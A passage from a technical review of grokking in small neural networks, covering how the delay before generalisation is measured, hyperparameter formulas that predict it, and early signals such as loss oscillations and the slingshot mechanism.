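# Forecasting the delay before grokking from early training signals

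## Grokking and the delay to be predicted

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly while doing little better than chance on examples it has not seen. Training continues unchanged, often for thousands more updates, and then accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to near 100%. The delay may last a few hundred updates or close to a million, and some networks never generalise during the experiment. Several research groups have tried to predict whether and when a network will generalise from the early part of its training run.

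According to Quanta Magazine (2024), researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident when they left a small network training far beyond the point at which engineers usually stop. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect and named it.

### The standard experiment

The usual task is clock arithmetic. The network is given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a fixed whole number called the modulus, and has to produce a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. All possible questions form a table of p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97. The experimenter trains the network on a random share r of the entries, called the training fraction, and holds back the rest. Each number enters the network as a bare symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Power and colleagues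 compare the task to a Sudoku in which the network sees some of the squares and has to fill in the others.

Training accuracy is the share of training entries that the network gets right, and held-out accuracy is the share of held-out entries it gets right (many papers call this "validation" or "test" accuracy). A random guess is right about 1% of the time when p = 97. A network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorizing each answer, but this does not raise held-out accuracy.

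Power and colleagues used a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with about 400,000 parameters. They tried a dozen operations, including addition, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations. Their best-known run learned division mod 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Held-out accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. That run is an extreme case. To show how late generalisation can start, the team switched off weight decay (explained below) and allowed ten times their usual limit of 100,000 steps.

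The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise almost together and there is almost no delay. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the network never generalised within the budget, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

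Later studies varied the setup. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs in addition mod 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, returned to permutations of five objects but used a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer.

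### Measuring the delay

The memorisation time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy reaches a set level, usually 99%. The grokking time, T_grok, is the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches a set level. The delay is T_grok minus T_mem.

The accuracy thresholds differ between papers. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, use 99% for both training and held-out accuracy. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, require 100% on both, while Jeong and colleagues require 100% in training but only 95% on held-out data. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, requires at least 98% held-out accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can fluctuate around the threshold at high learning rates. These differences matter little when held-out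 accuracy jumps quickly from chance to perfect, but they matter more when it rises slowly or unevenly.

In a typical run reported by Notsawo and colleagues, a transformer trained on half of the data for addition mod 97 memorised the training set before step 300 and reached full held-out accuracy at around step 7,000. The delay was about 6,700 steps, or more than 95% of the run. A second run of the same task had still not generalised when they stopped it at step 10,000.

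Timelines from other set-ups vary widely. The table adds one from *ExPLAIND* (2025), a paper on tracing a network's behaviour back to its training.

| Source | Task | T_mem | T_grok | Held-out level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | division mod 97, no weight decay | under 1,000 | near 1,000,000 | close to perfect |
| Notsawo and colleagues | addition mod 97 | under 300 | about 7,000 | 100% |
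| Truong and colleagues | addition mod 97 | 800 in nine of ten runs | 1,840 on average | 99% |
| *ExPLAIND* | addition mod 113 | about 800 | 1,939 | 100% |
| Jeong and colleagues | permutations of five objects | 390 at most | 64,050 (median) | 95% |

### The optimiser and its settings

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the optimiser moves the weights the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of each move. Weight decay, with strength λ, separately shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each update.

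Almost all grokking experiments use the optimiser AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In the form common in this literature, one update of the weights θ is

θ_new = (1 − ηλ) · θ_old − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The original paper leaves η out of the decay term. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. An older way to shrink weights adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Under plain Adam, the penalty's gradient is also divided by √v, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW applies the decay outside the division, so all weights shrink at the same rate. With the popular settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step removes 0.1% of every weight,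 and a weight with no other updates would halve in about 700 steps.

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and it measures the overall size of the weights. V is its square. In the runs of Truong and colleagues, V was about 3,900 at memorisation and about 300 after generalisation, so the norm fell from roughly 62 to 17.

A configuration is one choice of task, network and hyperparameters (settings picked before training, such as η, λ and r). A seed fixes the random part of a single run, which is the initial weights and the choice of entries in the training set. A forecaster must handle variation from both. Truong and colleagues ran ten seeds of one configuration and found delays between 800 and 1,400 steps, with a mean of 1,000. All the times in that experiment are multiples of 200, so some of this spread may reflect how often they took measurements. Four experiments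 in their paper use the same nominal settings, and the average T_grok in each was 1,686, 1,760, 1,840 and 2,100. The spread is larger on permutations. Jeong and colleagues ran twenty seeds, and every run had memorised the training set by step 390, but T_grok ranged from 27,600 to 160,500.

Hyperparameters change the delay even more. When Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average T_grok rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, and one of the five seeds at the lowest rate did not generalise. Notsawo and colleagues used that lowest rate as their default, with the same modulus, training fraction and weight decay, and saw generalisation near step 7,000. Their network had two layers instead of one, and they computed each update from the whole training set instead of batches of 512. Such details can apparently change the delay by a factor of ten or more, which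 is a reason to be careful with any rule fitted to a single set-up.

### Why a forecast would be useful

Xu points out that a network that has memorised its training set, with perfect training accuracy but poor held-out accuracy, might be about to grok or might never generalise. The two accuracy curves that experimenters usually plot therefore don't help them decide whether to continue the run.

Finding out which hyperparameters lead to grokking takes a lot of computation, because it means training many configurations to the end. Notsawo and colleagues wanted to reduce this by stopping hopeless runs early. They also had to decide when to count a run as failed, since nobody can train a network forever to show that it never generalises. For each training fraction, they estimated when a run with good hyperparameters generalises, and gave up on other runs 1,000 steps after that point. They acknowledge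 that an abandoned run might still have generalised later.

That worry is realistic. In a sweep over weight decay, Truong and colleagues found that all ten seeds generalised at λ = 0.1, after 12,700 steps on average, and that none did at λ = 0.01 within 15,000 steps. They class λ = 0.01 as a setting where grokking does not occur. But in the same sweep, T_grok grew sixfold when λ fell from 1 to 0.1. If the next tenfold cut had the same effect, the runs at λ = 0.01 would have needed about 75,000 steps, five times the limit. At λ = 2, three of the ten seeds generalised after more than 40,000 steps on average, so a limit of 15,000 steps would have counted those as failures too.

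A broader motive for predicting the delay is also that developers of large AI models would like to know in advance which abilities a model will acquire. Howe (2026) notes this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* and uses grokking as a small system on which to practise such forecasts.

### Memorising and generalising solutions

Many settings of the weights fit the same training set. A memorising solution reproduces the training answers without using the rule that connects them, so it fails on held-out entries. A generalising solution applies the rule and gets both sets right. Nanda and colleagues found that, on modular addition, this solution uses sines and cosines of the inputs. The common explanation of the delay is that training reaches a memorising solution first, and weight decay then slowly moves the network towards the generalising solution, which has a smaller weight norm.

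Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argued for a version of this. After memorisation, the loss and its gradient are nearly zero, so weight decay is the main force still moving the weights, and because it is weak, it moves them slowly. In their transformer trained on addition mod 113, the weight norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and had dropped below its starting value by the time the network generalised. When they held the norm fixed at a small value throughout training, the delay almost disappeared. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very small weight decay splits into a fast phase of fitting and a slow phase of norm reduction, which starts at a time of order 1/λ. Their theorem covers only the movement of the weights. They argue that this movement brings generalisation and check this on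 synthetic regression tasks. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved the whole sequence, including late generalisation, for one simple model, linear regression with weight decay.

A related account focuses on circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one computation, rather than on the norm. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Varma and colleagues (2023) in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the same network, and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

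All this is best treated as a hypothesis. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, and Liu and colleagues themselves saw delayed generalisation without it on a dataset of molecules, which they attributed to an implicit pull towards smaller weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyses a setting in which grokking needs no weight decay. Jeong and colleagues pose the most direct challenge. They believe that the network spends the delay searching for a particular low-dimensional subspace, which they can calculate from the task before training. Confining the network's input representation to that subspace from the start cut the median T_grok from 64,050 steps to 150, and the network still generalised after they removed weight decay. In their unconfined runs, however, weight decay had a large effect on how long the search took. So a forecast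 based on the norm could work reasonably well even if generalisation does not consist of a shrinking norm.

Early prediction is conceivable because the change inside the network is gradual. Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising mechanism builds up during the plateau, before held-out accuracy jumps. Researchers have looked for early signs of the coming change in the oscillations of the training loss, the decay of the weight norm, the structure of the learned representation, the entropy and rank of the network's internal matrices, and the curvature of the loss.

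## What counts as a forecast, and what hyperparameters alone predict

Papers on early signs of grokking make four kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse:

- This run will grok. The answer is yes or no, without a date. Notsawo and colleagues make this claim when they use oscillations in the first few hundred steps.
- This run will grok at around step 7,000. This is harder to get right, and the error can be counted in steps.
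- This run is grokking now. The signal changes together with held-out accuracy or only just before it. Howe calls this a nowcast.
- Runs that grokked differed in some quantity from runs that did not. Here a researcher compares finished runs and already knows how each one ended.

A difference found in hindsight is weak evidence, because when researchers compare many quantities across few runs, some will differ by luck. To make a forecast, they must fix the quantity and the threshold before applying them to new runs.

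An accurate ranking can make a nowcast look more useful than it is. Howe found a rule based on the training loss that ranked 30 small language models almost perfectly by when they would acquire a certain ability. But the rule typically gave only 50 steps' notice of an ability that took between 5,650 and 7,400 steps to appear.

### Scoring an alarm

In this invented example, a program monitors a signal in ten training runs and can raise one alarm per run to predict that the network will generalise. The experimenter stops every run at step 20,000. In runs G, H and I, they have randomly shuffled the training answers, so there is no rule to learn and the network can never generalise.

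| Run | Step of alarm | T_grok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| E | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| F | no alarm | 9,000 |
| G | no alarm | never (shuffled answers) |
| H | 2,500 | never (shuffled answers) |
| I | no alarm | never (shuffled answers) |
| J | 6,000 | not by step 20,000 |

The lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the event it predicts. It is 3,000 steps for run A, 4,500 for B and 8,000 for C. For D it is only 100 steps, or 2% of T_grok, so that alarm is really a nowcast. The alarm on E came 500 steps too late. F generalised without any alarm, which is a miss. The median lead depends on how we count E and F. It is 3,750 steps if we exclude both, 3,000 if we include E as zero (as in Howe's scoring), and 1,550 if we include F as zero too.

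A negative run is one that never generalises, and any alarm raised on it is a false alarm. Of the three negative runs, G, H and I, only H has an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is one in three. Lead times mean little without this rate, because a program that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would have no misses and the longest possible leads, but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The false-alarm rate is also imprecise when there are few negative runs. Howe aims for a rate of at most 5% and requires at least five negative runs both to set the alarm threshold and to test it. Five is still very few, since one false alarm in five runs is a rate of 20%.

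Run J is censored, meaning that the experimenter stopped it before it generalised and knows only that its T_grok is above 20,000 steps. Its alarm could be false, or it could correctly predict generalisation at, say, step 25,000. Counting J as a negative run would raise the false-alarm rate from 33% to 50%. Censored runs also distort averages. The six runs that generalised have a mean T_grok of about 6,800 steps, but if J eventually generalises, the mean of all seven is at least about 8,700.

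For this reason Howe separates censored runs from runs that have learned a structure that blocks generalisation, and from runs the experimenter built to fail, such as G, H and I. Only the runs built to fail are known from the start to be negatives. Most grokking papers have no such runs and instead use as negatives the runs that had not generalised when the budget ran out.

### When has a network generalised?

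Lead times also depend on how the event is defined. In Xu's Dyck task, a transformer trained on just 50 bracket sequences predicts how deeply nested each position is. At the highest learning rate, 0.01, held-out accuracy crossed the 98% threshold 80 to 87 times per run. One run first crossed it at step 900 but did not stay above it for three consecutive evaluations until step 11,900.

Xu uses the later step, 11,900, as T_grok. The paper's warning signal, the commutator defect (a measure of how much the order of two updates matters), also passed its threshold at step 900, so the reported lead is 11,000 steps. It would be zero if the first crossing counted as the event. The choice also changes the apparent effect of the learning rate. The three runs at 0.01 have an average T_grok of about 6,200 steps, against 4,900 at 0.001, so the higher rate looks slower. Using 900 instead of 11,900 would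 lower the 0.01 average to 2,500.

Both definitions are valid. Someone who wants a usable network cares about step 11,900, while someone studying when the general rule first becomes available to the network may care about step 900. But a forecast made 11,000 steps ahead is much less impressive if the run had already reached 98% accuracy once than if it was still at chance.

The accuracy threshold can also affect how many runs count as grokked. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition mod 10 and counted a run as grokked if it ever reached 70% held-out accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.1, nine of ten seeds met this threshold, but only seven reached 80%.

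Held-out accuracy may fall even after staying high for a long time. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer perceptron on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Held-out accuracy rose steeply after about 100,000 steps, peaked near one million, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A small transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin call this collapse anti-grokking. With a little weight decay, the perceptron's held-out accuracy fell only very slightly.

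Anti-grokking differs from "ungrokking", which Varma and colleagues described, in which a network loses its generalisation after further training on a smaller dataset. Anti-grokking happens with the original dataset, as *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) points out. In a follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the step at which the collapse began varied modestly between seeds but always came after successful generalisation.

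Prakash and Martin also looked for signs of the collapse in the weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should make it look like random noise, and checked for eigenvalues far too large for a random matrix. In the perceptron they found none at peak accuracy and several after the collapse. A second measure, α, describes how slowly the distribution of eigenvalues tails off in the unshuffled matrix. They report that α fell below its critical value of 2 just after accuracy had dropped. Although they call α an early warning, this is detection, not a forecast, by the definitions above.

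A forecast of T_grok therefore predicts when good accuracy will arrive, but not how long it will last. Few grokking experiments run long enough to measure this.

### Predictions made before training

Some of the variation in T_grok is predictable from the hyperparameters before the first update. An early signal is useful only if it improves on that prediction.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, provides the broadest such baseline. The study used perceptrons with two hidden layers on two tasks, addition mod 113 and division mod 97. It combined three network widths H with four values each of the training fraction r, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, which makes 384 configurations. Each had one seed and up to 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy and 59 did not. A power law fitted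 to the 297 successful runs gave

T_grok ∝ H^−0.27 · r^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

Doubling the training data divides T_grok by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. A configuration that needs 10,000 steps with 30% of the table should need about 2,400 steps with 60%. Doubling the weight decay divides T_grok by about 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the width by 1.2.

Kataria concludes that data matters most, which is true per doubling. But the experiment varied weight decay and learning rate over a much wider range than the training fraction, and over the whole sweep data and weight decay matter about equally. Going from the lowest to the highest value changes the predicted T_grok by a factor of about 11 for data, 9 for weight decay, 5.5 for learning rate and 1.5 for width.

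The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T_grok (R² = 0.732). Adding a term for the task and interactions between hyperparameters raises this to 82%. In one such interaction, weight decay matters less when there is plenty of data.

Kataria also tested the extended formula on new settings by removing all runs with one value of a hyperparameter, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the removed runs. The median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 and the 90th percentile was a factor of 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the hyperparameter. So if the formula predicts 10,000 steps, an actual value of 7,000 or 15,000 would be ordinary. An early signal that predicts T_grok to within a factor of two across many configurations does no better than the formula.

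The fit leaves out the 59 censored runs, many of them at low weight decay, so it probably understates how much low weight decay slows grokking. Kataria also used survival analysis to fit a second model that includes these runs. That model correctly predicts which of two runs generalises first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every hyperparameter had an effect in the same direction as in the first fit.

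Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay (λ) of about 1, memorisation is stable and the network does not go on to generalise. Nearly all configurations grokked at λ = 1 or above, but fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. The runs that did not grok are censored, so they may just have been slow. When Kataria repeated one configuration with λ = 0.1, all five seeds generalised, after about 13,000 steps on average.

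A power law also implies that more weight decay always helps, which is false outside the range of the fit. In Ootani's tiny transformer, the share of seeds that grokked rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% at λ = 0.1, then fell to zero at λ = 1. The exponents also evidently depend on the type of network and how it is trained, since the sweep by Truong and colleagues implies a learning-rate exponent of roughly −1.6 instead of −0.50.

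### A formula for the amount of data

The cut-off that Notsawo and colleagues used for hopeless runs comes from a formula for the training fraction alone:

T_grok = a · r^−γ + b

Here T_grok is the first step with 100% held-out accuracy. The reported values for addition mod 97 are γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10^15 and b = 1,442.63. For permutations of five objects (the group S5), they are γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10^6 and b = 0.

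They define r as a share between 0 and 1, but the constants make sense only if r is in percent. With r = 0.5, the formula for addition gives about 2 × 10^17 steps. With r = 50, it gives about 1,520 steps, of which the first term contributes about 80. With r = 30, it gives about 5,600 steps, of which the first term contributes about 4,160. For permutations, the formula gives about 18,300 steps at 50% and 33,400 at 30%.

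The constant b is a minimum delay that more data cannot reduce, so the effect of doubling the data depends on the starting point. For addition, going from 20% to 40% reduces T_grok from about 97,000 steps to 1,900, a factor of 51. Going from 30% to 60% reduces it by a factor of 3.8, close to Kataria's 4.1. For permutations, every doubling reduces it by a factor of 2.3. The rule that doubling the data makes grokking four times faster is therefore at best an average over one set of experiments.

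For addition with half the data, the cut-off (the formula's prediction plus 1,000 steps) is at about step 2,500. But the example run that Notsawo and colleagues plot for that task and training fraction generalised near step 7,000, so a run can take several times longer than the formula predicts and still generalise.

Xu and colleagues' proof for linear regression also bounds the times involved. Held-out error stays high for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), while their bound on the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on λ. With their default experimental settings, the proof guarantees that held-out error takes at least 12,000 steps to become small.

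### Why these formulas cannot rank seeds

Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, so a formula based on hyperparameters gives them the same prediction. It cannot predict which run will generalise first, however accurate it is across configurations.

How much this matters depends on the spread between seeds. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8%. One very fast configuration reached 68%, but for most of the others there was little left to predict. Xu found a much larger spread with three seeds of one configuration on SCAN, a task of translating simple English commands into sequences of actions. The three runs grokked after 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000 steps.

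Some of this variation may be impossible to predict before training. Ootani trained 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The data, initial weights and order of the examples were identical, so the number of threads affected only the order in which the computer added numbers, and hence the rounding errors. With one thread 74 runs grokked, and with four 81 did, but 49 seeds grokked in only one of the two versions. A formula could have predicted the overall rate of about 25%, but the outcome for those 49 seeds depended on rounding. An early signal might still help if the two versions of a run diverge well before one of them generalises. These runs are unusual, however, because memorisation came only shortly before generalisation.

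A formula can distinguish seeds if it includes something that differs between them. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), whom Notsawo and colleagues credit with first predicting the power law, give such a formula for a very simple model in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*. In that model, the delay depends on the average and the smallest value in the random training sample. The hyperparameters alone therefore give a probability distribution of delays, and the sample determines the actual delay. Kataria's power law includes nothing that differs between seeds.

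Predicting across configurations and predicting across seeds are therefore separate tests with different baselines. A signal has to predict T_grok better than a formula like Kataria's when the configuration varies, and better than the average T_grok of the other seeds when only the seed varies. That average is accurate when the spread across seeds is 8% and nearly useless when it is ninefold.

A signal can also seem to predict T_grok across configurations without adding any information beyond the hyperparameters. A lower learning rate slows almost everything in training, including the fall in loss, the shrinking of the weights and generalisation. Nearly any measure of early speed will therefore correlate with T_grok across runs with different learning rates. To find out whether the signal adds anything, a researcher has to compare runs with the same hyperparameters or check how well the signal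 predicts the formula's error.

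## Oscillations in the early training loss

A signal that improves on the hyperparameter formulas has to come from the run itself. The easiest to obtain is the training loss, which experimenters record anyway. Notsawo and colleagues noticed that the learning curves of networks that grok oscillate. They proposed measuring these oscillations over the first 400 steps to predict whether a network will later generalise. In their example run on addition mod 97, step 400 comes at least 100 steps after memorisation and about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

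### Computing the spectral energy

The method has four steps:

1. Record the training loss at each of the first 400 steps.
2. Remove the slow trend, which is the general decline of the loss, so that only the ups and downs around zero remain.
3. Apply the Fourier transform, which rewrites the remaining curve as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency.
4. Square the strengths and add them up. The total is the spectral energy of the loss.

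This total equals the sum of the squared values of the curve after step 2 (with suitable scaling) by Parseval's theorem, so anyone who wants only the total can skip the Fourier transform.

These two invented loss curves have the same trend, a steady fall from 4.0 to 0.5 over eight steps:

| Curve | Loss at steps 1 to 8 | Loss minus trend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1, 3.4, 3.1, 2.4, 2.1, 1.4, 1.1, 0.4 | +0.1, −0.1, repeating |
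| B | 4.3, 3.8, 2.7, 2.2, 2.3, 1.8, 0.7, 0.2 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3, repeating |

The spectral energy is 8 × 0.1² = 0.08 for A and 8 × 0.3² = 0.72 for B, nine times as much. The Fourier transform would also show that A's wave repeats every two steps and B's every four.

Without step 2, the energies would be 51.5 and 54.1, which are almost equal because the trend alone contributes 51. Subtracting only the average loss is not enough, since it leaves 11.0 and 13.6. A third curve that fell smoothly from 4.0 to only 2.25 would have a raw energy of 80.8, the highest of the three, even though it does not oscillate. If any of the trend remains, the energy partly measures how slowly the network learns.

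The paper describes this step inconsistently. Notsawo and colleagues write that they remove the trend with a low-pass filter, but a low-pass filter keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Applied to A and B, it would keep the shared trend and delete the difference between them, so the method needs a high-pass filter. They also write in their abstract, and repeat in their blog post, that the signal measures "low-frequency components" of the loss. They may mean waves that are slower than the step-to-step jitter but faster than the trend. In that case the method needs two cut-off frequencies, and they give neither. The shorter abstract listed by the ICLR conference no longer mentions low frequencies.

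### Why oscillations might carry information

Notsawo and colleagues borrow three measures that Hjorth introduced in 1970 to describe recordings of brain waves. If F(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and m_n = ∫ ωⁿ |F(ω)|² dω, then:

- Activity is m₀, the spectral energy.
- Mobility is √(m₂/m₀), a kind of average frequency. It is 2 for curve A and about 1.4 for curve B, if differences between steps replace derivatives. A oscillates faster than B, but more weakly.
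- Complexity is √(m₄/m₂) and describes how much the curve differs from a pure sine wave. Hjorth's own definition also divides by the mobility, so that a pure sine wave scores exactly 1.

The published results use only activity. The other two measures connect the loss curve to the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. If training took infinitely small steps straight downhill, the loss L would obey

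dL/dt = −‖G‖² and d²L/dt² = 2 Σ λᵢ ⟨G, vᵢ⟩²

Here G is the gradient, and λᵢ is the curvature of the landscape in the direction vᵢ. Multiplying the strength of each wave by its frequency has the same effect as differentiating the curve. So m₂ reflects the size of the gradient during the 400 steps, and m₄ reflects the curvature along the network's path.

This derivation cannot explain the oscillations, however. Under its assumptions the loss never rises, because −‖G‖² is never positive. Real training takes steps of finite size, and for plain gradient descent with learning rate η the change in loss is approximately

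L_new − L_old ≈ −η‖G‖² + ½η² Σ λᵢ ⟨G, vᵢ⟩²

The loss rises if the second term is larger than the first, which happens when the gradient points mostly along directions with a curvature above 2/η. In a valley with the shape L = ½λx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. A step with ηλ = 0.5 moves the network halfway to the bottom, while one with ηλ = 2.1 moves it to −1.1x on the opposite wall and increases the loss by 21%. The oscillations therefore depend on the learning rate as much as on the landscape. AdamW changes the threshold because it rescales the step for every weight. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of a falling loss does not hold for such optimisers.

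They picture the memorising solution as a valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. The network bounces between the walls while it moves slowly along the floor, and it generalises once it escapes. In support, they found that two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variance of the weights during training. They also cite a comparison of over 40 measures by Jiang and colleagues (2019), which suggested that networks generalise better when the first phase of training is difficult. This picture explains why a network that groks might oscillate. But a valley with steep walls may not lead to a solution that generalises, so the picture doesn't explain why a network that never generalises would oscillate differently.

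### The experiment

Notsawo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition mod 97 and on permutations of five objects. For several training fractions, they trained the model for 10,000 steps with each combination of learning rate and weight decay in a grid. They drew two heat maps with the same axes, one of final held-out accuracy and one of the spectral energy in the first 400 steps. They also plotted accuracy against energy.

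They report that the two maps look similar and conclude that the energy can serve as a proxy for upcoming grokking. In their blog post they mention a "strong correlation" but give no coefficient. In the conference abstract they go further and state that "certain oscillations forecast grokking in extended training".

The paper doesn't report enough to score such a forecast. It gives no energy threshold that separates the two outcomes, so readers can't count misses or false alarms, and it reports no classification accuracy or test on held-out runs. It also doesn't compare the energy across seeds with the same hyperparameters, although a separate experiment on the dimension of the network's representations used two to five seeds.

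Even the direction of the effect is unclear. Notsawo and colleagues saw the most generalisation at small learning rates and small weight decay, but they also write that large learning rates increase the oscillations without leading directly to grokking. They think either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative. A user who measures high energy in a new run therefore wouldn't know whether it is a good sign.

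The heat maps also show a broader outcome than grokking. For simplicity, Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalises as grokking, even if there is hardly any delay. Their negatives are runs with poor held-out accuracy at step 10,000, which are censored because they might have generalised later. The signal therefore at best predicts whether a network will generalise within 10,000 steps.

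The fixed 400-step window is also a problem because it may cover memorisation and the start of the plateau at a high learning rate, but only the first part of the descent at a very low one. The energies in one heat map can therefore come from different phases of training.

### Does the energy add to the known hyperparameters?

The heat maps compare runs with different hyperparameters, so the match between the maps may add nothing to what the experimenter already knows. The learning rate, for example, affects both generalisation and the size of the oscillations. The plots of accuracy against energy have the same weakness.

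A better test would use a learning rate at which about half of the seeds generalise. If the seeds that generalised had a different energy from the others, the signal would add information beyond the learning rate.

The maps may partly separate stable from unstable training. In Kataria's sweep, described in the previous section, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay made grokking faster. Notsawo and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate makes grokking happen earlier, but only up to a threshold that depends on the weight decay. Since generalisation was most common at low learning rates and weak weight decay, much of their grid probably lies beyond that threshold.

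The signal could still be useful for a new type of network whose good settings nobody knows yet. But the same energy would have to mean the same thing in different networks, and the experiment used only one.

### The slingshot mechanism

Notsawo and colleagues relate their oscillations to an effect that Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, had described a year earlier. They trained a two-layer transformer on division mod 97 without weight decay. It fitted the training set by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Long after memorisation, the network went through repeated cycles:

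1. The norm of the last layer's weights grows quickly. The training loss stays low, and the features (the values that the earlier layers compute from the input) hardly change.
2. The training loss suddenly spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong.
3. The norm levels off and the features change quickly. Held-out accuracy often jumps around this point.

Thilak and colleagues found these cycles with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent. They report that, without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

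Their main evidence comes from varying ε, the small constant in Adam's update. They saw slingshots and grokking with the usual value of 10⁻⁸, but neither with 10⁻⁵, even after 500,000 steps. They explain this with a simplified optimiser, which is certain to converge if the curvature stays below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for the smaller ε and 0.02 for the larger one, so with the larger ε the curvature can be a thousand times higher before the weights are at risk of diverging.

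This doesn't prove that slingshots cause grokking, because a large ε also makes Adam's steps very small when gradients are tiny, by dominating the denominator of the update. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that this effect alone can stop learning that would continue with a smaller ε.

Other experiments show more directly that slingshots are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. As Thilak and colleagues increased weight decay, both the slingshots and the long delay disappeared and the network generalised quickly, although training was still unstable at times. Normalising the features and the last layer's weights also gave good held-out accuracy without a clear slingshot on several tasks. Some runs in their survey of tasks and ε values had slingshots but did not grok.

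Notsawo and colleagues tried to suppress the spikes by clipping the gradient, which means shrinking it whenever its norm exceeds a limit. The spikes became smaller, and the model still generalised, but later. Some spikes remained visible near the solution, and the slower generalisation might have nothing to do with the spikes, so this is limited evidence about whether they affect generalisation. Lowering the learning rate also made the spikes smaller and delayed generalisation.

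Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They trained a transformer on half of the table for addition mod 97 and changed only which half they used. In a random split, a network may train on 60 + 50 and be tested on 50 + 60. They instead kept every mirrored pair together, either both in the training set or both outside it. Across ten seeds with different splits, held-out accuracy stayed low, but the slingshot spikes still appeared in the training loss.

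The split matters because a random half of the table contains at least one version of about 75% of the mirrored pairs, while their split contains only 50%. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together towards 70%. Tian and colleagues call the failure anti-grokking, but Prakash and Martin use that name for a different failure, a late collapse. For forecasting, it matters that the runs had the same learning rate, weight decay, network and number of training examples, and that the presence of spikes did not distinguish those that would generalise from those that would not.

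### Rounding errors as the cause of the spikes

Prieto and colleagues investigated why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once every training answer is correct, multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. For example, if the correct answer scores 2 and the only other answer scores 0, doubling the scores reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation and found that it dominates the updates after memorisation.

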